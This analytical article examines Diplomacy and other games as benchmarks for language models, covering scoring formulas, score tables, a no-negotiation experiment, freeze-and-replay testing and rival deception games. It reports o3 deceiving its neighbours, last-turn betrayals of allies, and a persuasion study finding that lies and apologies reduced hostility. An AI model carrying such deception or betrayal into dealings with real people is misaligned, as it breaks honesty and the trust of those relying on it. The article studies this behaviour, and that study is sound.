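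Every player would gain if all disarmed, but a player that disarms alone risks being attacked. A proof for a simplified map shows that at least six players can make such a peace stable. Each player takes one neighboring center and disbands its units at an agreed time, and if anyone cheats, the others seize the cheater's centers. Disarming earlier earns everyone more points but makes the players more dependent on one another to punish a cheater. If they disarm exactly two years before the game ends, too little time remains to punish a cheater, and the arrangement can fail.

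Language models then played both versions, with similar software and ten-year games in most experiments. Players took fewer centers from one another under the welfare rules than under the standard ones. This is direct evidence that the rules affect how warlike models appear, although the prompts also had to describe different goals. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, two leading models of 2023, did well on a measure that multiplies the players' scores together, so the result is zero if any player ends with nothing.

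They did well mostly by disarming together, which left them highly vulnerable to a player designed to exploit them. A peaceful record under these rules can therefore come from naivety, just as a deceitful record in Duffy's game can come from ordinary competitive play. Having o3 and Claude play under both sets of rules would reveal more about their characters than either game alone. If o3 kept deceiving its neighbors when peace was the better strategy, the rules would no longer be a good excuse for its deception.

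## Turning the games into a repeatable comparison

The livestream could not show which model played Diplomacy best, because each model had only a few games and its country and opponents kept changing. There are about 160 million ways to assign seven of the 18 models to the seven countries, and averaging out the differences in country and opponents would have taken a huge number of games.

For the research paper, Duffy and colleagues therefore held everything fixed except the model they were testing. That model always plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, play the other powers. Each turn has three rounds of messages before players submit orders, and the game stops at the end of 1925 if nobody has won. Every model plays 20 games with the baseline prompts. Diplomacy has no dice, so the games differ mainly because language models give different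 answers to the same prompt.

Devstral-Small's weights are public, so anyone can download the same version and test a new model against the same opponents years later. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its servers, which could make the same test impossible to repeat.

### Scoring a game

Most games of Diplomacy end without a win for the model being tested, so a plain count of wins would waste much of the information. The team combined survival, territory and speed in one number:

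Game Score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win)

Y_alive is the year in which the model lost its last center, or 1925 if it survived. SC is the number of supply centers it held at that point. W is 1 if the model won and 0 otherwise, so only a winner gets the last term, which counts the years left in the game. The paper doesn't specify how to count years, but the published scores make sense only if they are counted from 1900.

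| What happens to France | Calculation | Game Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loses its last center in 1910 | 10 + 0 | 10 |
| Survives to 1925 with its three home centers | 25 + 3 | 28 |
| Survives to 1925 with 10 centers | 25 + 10 | 35 |
| Survives to 1925 with 17 centers | 25 + 17 | 42 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centers | 25 + 18 + 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centers | 25 + 18 + 10 | 53 |

Under the Game Score, a win in the last year is worth only one point more than finishing with 17 centers. But the order prompt presents 18 centers as the only acceptable result, and the published prompts never mention the Game Score. A model with 14 centers in 1924 that follows the prompt literally should take any risk to gain four more, even though failing would lower its score.

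### The scores

The August 2025 version of the paper by Duffy and colleagues lists scores for 12 models next to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

| Model | Game Score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
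| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The margins appear to be 95% confidence intervals. If so, 20 games are enough to separate the top six models from the bottom five, but not to rank the top six. Even o3's lead of 3.1 points over Llama 3.3 could be due to chance. Halving the margins would take four times as many games.

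Duffy and colleagues note that the models differ less here than on ordinary language benchmarks, and suggest that strategic reasoning may level off at fairly small model sizes. A simpler explanation is that the formula gives 25 points to any model that survives to 1925, however badly it otherwise plays. o3's score is 1.4 times Gemma's with those points included and nearly four times Gemma's without them.

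The paper also reports a correlation of 0.651 between the Game Score and the Arena rating, and presents it as a sign that the benchmark ranks models sensibly. That correlation is fairly strong (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), but it depends almost entirely on the four highest scorers. Among the other eight models, it is about zero. Llama 3.3 has the lowest Arena rating of all 12 models but comes sixth, while Mistral-Small has a higher rating and comes eleventh. Eight models are too few to prove that the two measures are unrelated in that range, but the paper's appendix is wrong to claim that models with higher Arena ratings "consistently" do better.

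The claim that larger models play better is also hard to check. Developers haven't published the sizes of four of the 12 models, including o3, and Llama 3.3 scored slightly above a Qwen3 model with more than three times as many parameters. Some of the gap between strong and weak models may come from errors in writing orders, since the engine rejected some of every model's orders as invalid.

It is unclear how many models the team tested. The introduction says 13, and the methods section says 16 but then lists 25, counting two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro separately. The table of scores has 12 models, two of which are not on that list. Perhaps the list includes models that appeared only in other experiments. The table has no Claude model, so it can't be used to compare o3 with Claude.

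The fixed conditions allow a fairer comparison of the models' styles. The team measured aggression by running the messages from 20 games per model through a small program trained to recognize emotions in text. Kimi K2 was aggressive early and then leveled off, Qwen3 became more aggressive as the game went on, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed mild throughout. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still finished about a point apart, so a model evidently did not need threatening language to score well.

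Testing a model over a set of 20 games cost between $15, for Mistral-Small, and $250, for o3. Cheap opponents are a large part of why the tests are affordable. When Mistral-Small plays, small models fill all seven seats, so each seat costs about $2 per set. Nearly all of the $250 must therefore have gone to o3's single seat, and filling all seven seats with o3 would cost about $1,700.

### Playing without talking

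o3 and Kimi K2 finished almost level, but their opponents rated them very differently. The team averaged the relationship scores that the other powers gave the tested model, comparing models at the same army size because ratings usually fall as a player's army grows. o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbors even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships were holding it back.

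To find out, they ran the benchmark again for both models with no negotiation at all.

| | o3's lead over Kimi K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With negotiation | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without negotiation | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. A gap of 0.65 points would be unremarkable, but a gap of 3.1 points or more would occur only about one time in 50. This fits the idea that alliances restrain o3.

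However, the idea depends on whether o3's lead grew when the talking stopped, and the team doesn't report a test of that. The two p-values imply that chance alone would produce a change this large nearly four times in ten. So the experiment is good evidence that o3 is better at the silent game, but weak evidence that friendship lowers its score when players can talk.

The lead could also be larger because the six Devstral-Small powers can't organize against France without messages, which could help whichever model has the better tactics. The game records would allow a more direct test of whether alliances restrain o3. If they do, o3 should pass up easy captures more often when the center belongs to a power it rates as an ally than when it belongs to an enemy.

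### Replaying a single moment

Whole games are an inefficient way to test a small change, such as a new sentence in a prompt, because so much else can happen in 25 in-game years. The team instead uses Critical State Analysis, which Every also calls "freeze-and-replay". They save a game at a chosen moment, change one thing, and run only that turn 30 to 120 times.

In the earlier example of Italy's attack on Trieste, a researcher could stop the game just before Italy asks Germany for support, replay the turn 100 times with a polite request and 100 times with a threat, and count how often Germany writes the support order. Every replay starts from the same position, so luck earlier in the game can't affect the comparison.

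Duffy and colleagues estimate that this uses about one-eightieth as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as the same number of full games to 1930. The figure is plausible, since a game to 1930 has 60 spring and fall turns and the prompts get longer as armies grow. The saving would be somewhat smaller compared with the benchmark's own games, which end in 1925. A set of 120 replays cost less than $10.

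The team used the method for the prompt changes that reduced failed orders. In a separate persuasion study, where Mistral-Small played all the hostile powers, the team found that lies and apologies reduced hostility more often than reasoned argument did.

The method measures only immediate effects. It can show that a threat makes Germany more likely to help, but not whether Germany takes revenge three years later or whether Italy wins more games by making threats. The result is also specific to the position the researcher picked. A prompt that helps in a crowded position in 1920 may make no difference in 1901, so researchers need to test several different moments before concluding much about the whole game.

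### The price of fixed conditions

Duffy and colleagues list the main restrictions themselves: one country, a stop in 1925, three rounds of talks and a narrow choice of opponents.

France is an easy country to start as. It has sea on two sides, and few rivals can quickly reach the two unowned centers of Spain and Portugal. Austria-Hungary often has to talk its neighbors out of attacking in the first year or two. A model with good tactics and poor diplomacy could therefore do well in the benchmark as France but badly as Austria-Hungary. Playing three games as each of the seven countries would take only 21 games, though the scores would vary more and the margins of error would widen.

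The weak opponents are a bigger problem. Kimi K2 bullied Italy when Devstral-Small played it, but as Turkey it gave way to o3's Russia, even passing on information about Italy in its final message, and had lost its last center by fall 1905. The benchmark's formula would have given that game a score of 5, while Kimi K2 averaged 40.6 as France. The team takes this as a sign that Kimi K2 adapts to the strength of its opponents. The two games can't prove that, because they also differed in country and position, but they show that a high score against six weak players is little guarantee of success against stronger ones.

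Fixed opponents will also stop being useful as models improve. With the most aggressive prompt, even Devstral-Small won almost every game as France. A much stronger model might win nearly every game, leaving only the speed of its wins to distinguish it from other strong models. Duffy had wanted a test that gets harder as models get better, but the benchmark keeps its opponents fixed so that scores from different months can be compared.

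Finally, every model can read in its prompt when the game will end. A model that betrays an ally in the last turn can gain a center or two, and the victim has no time to respond. The livestreamed games could last more than 40 game years, which gave victims much more time to retaliate.

### Later runs and rival games

The published benchmark scores are for models from 2025. In August 2025, Every added GPT-5 and a version of Claude Sonnet 4 to the comparison of plain and aggressive prompts. It also announced a September tournament, "Battle of the Bots", with $1,000 for the person whose prompt played best. Other users have made 88 copies of the code, according to Good Start Labs' GitHub page, but we can't tell from that number what they did with them.

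CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* listing includes slightly newer models, up to late 2025. It ranks Gemini 3 Pro first with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. But the company, which sells tests of this kind, doesn't explain where the results come from or what the percentages measure, so they can't show whether newer models play better.

Unlike Duffy's experiment, which compared models, Softmax's *Cogplomacy* compares prompts written by people. In this online Diplomacy league, which had reached its 475th round in 2026, Claude plays all seven powers using the competitors' prompts. The software assigns countries at random and hides who is playing which, so competitors can't write prompts that favor a friend from an earlier game. If nobody wins, each power is scored by its share of the supply centers, and ratings carry over from round to round.

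Cogplomacy also has a neat way to decide what counts as a broken promise. A player's message can include a formal pledge to keep the peace, stay out of a province or support someone. The software checks the pledge against the orders and records a broken one as a "stab", so no language model is needed to classify whether "Let's attack Trieste" was a promise. But a player can still mislead everyone in ordinary prose, which the software doesn't check.

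*Agent Island*, a working paper about a game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion, takes another approach to the problem of changing opponents. Instead of fixing them, it adjusts for them with a statistical method called a Plackett–Luce model. This gives each player a strength, s, and estimates its chance of winning as

chance that player i wins = s_i / (sum of all players' strengths).

A player of strength 2 should win 2 games in 8 against six players of strength 1, but 1 in 7 against six players of its own strength. The method therefore gives more credit for beating strong opponents, and the version in *Agent Island* also estimates the uncertainty in each player's strength. The method would need an extra term for each country, and far more games, to work on Duffy's livestream.

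Google's Game Arena, run with the data science site Kaggle, began with chess in 2025. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced the addition of poker, to test how models handle risk, and Werewolf, in which a team of villagers tries to identify hidden werewolves by talking. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in both chess and Werewolf at the time. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), newer models play Blood on the Clocktower, a similar but more elaborate game than Werewolf. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found that they could come up with brilliant joint schemes and bluffs but were still limited in planning over a long game.

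These games measure skill at lying better than Diplomacy does, because the teams are fixed and it is clear who has to deceive whom. That also makes them less useful for Duffy's question about trust. A werewolf has to lie, so its lies don't show what it would do if it had a choice, as France does in Diplomacy when it decides whether to keep its word to Italy.

Two other projects cover things the benchmark leaves out. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares models' tactics with those of human players and examines which tactics are associated with success. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and found little sign that they learned from experience. Duffy's benchmark can't test this, because the tested model starts each of its 20 games with no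 memory of the others.
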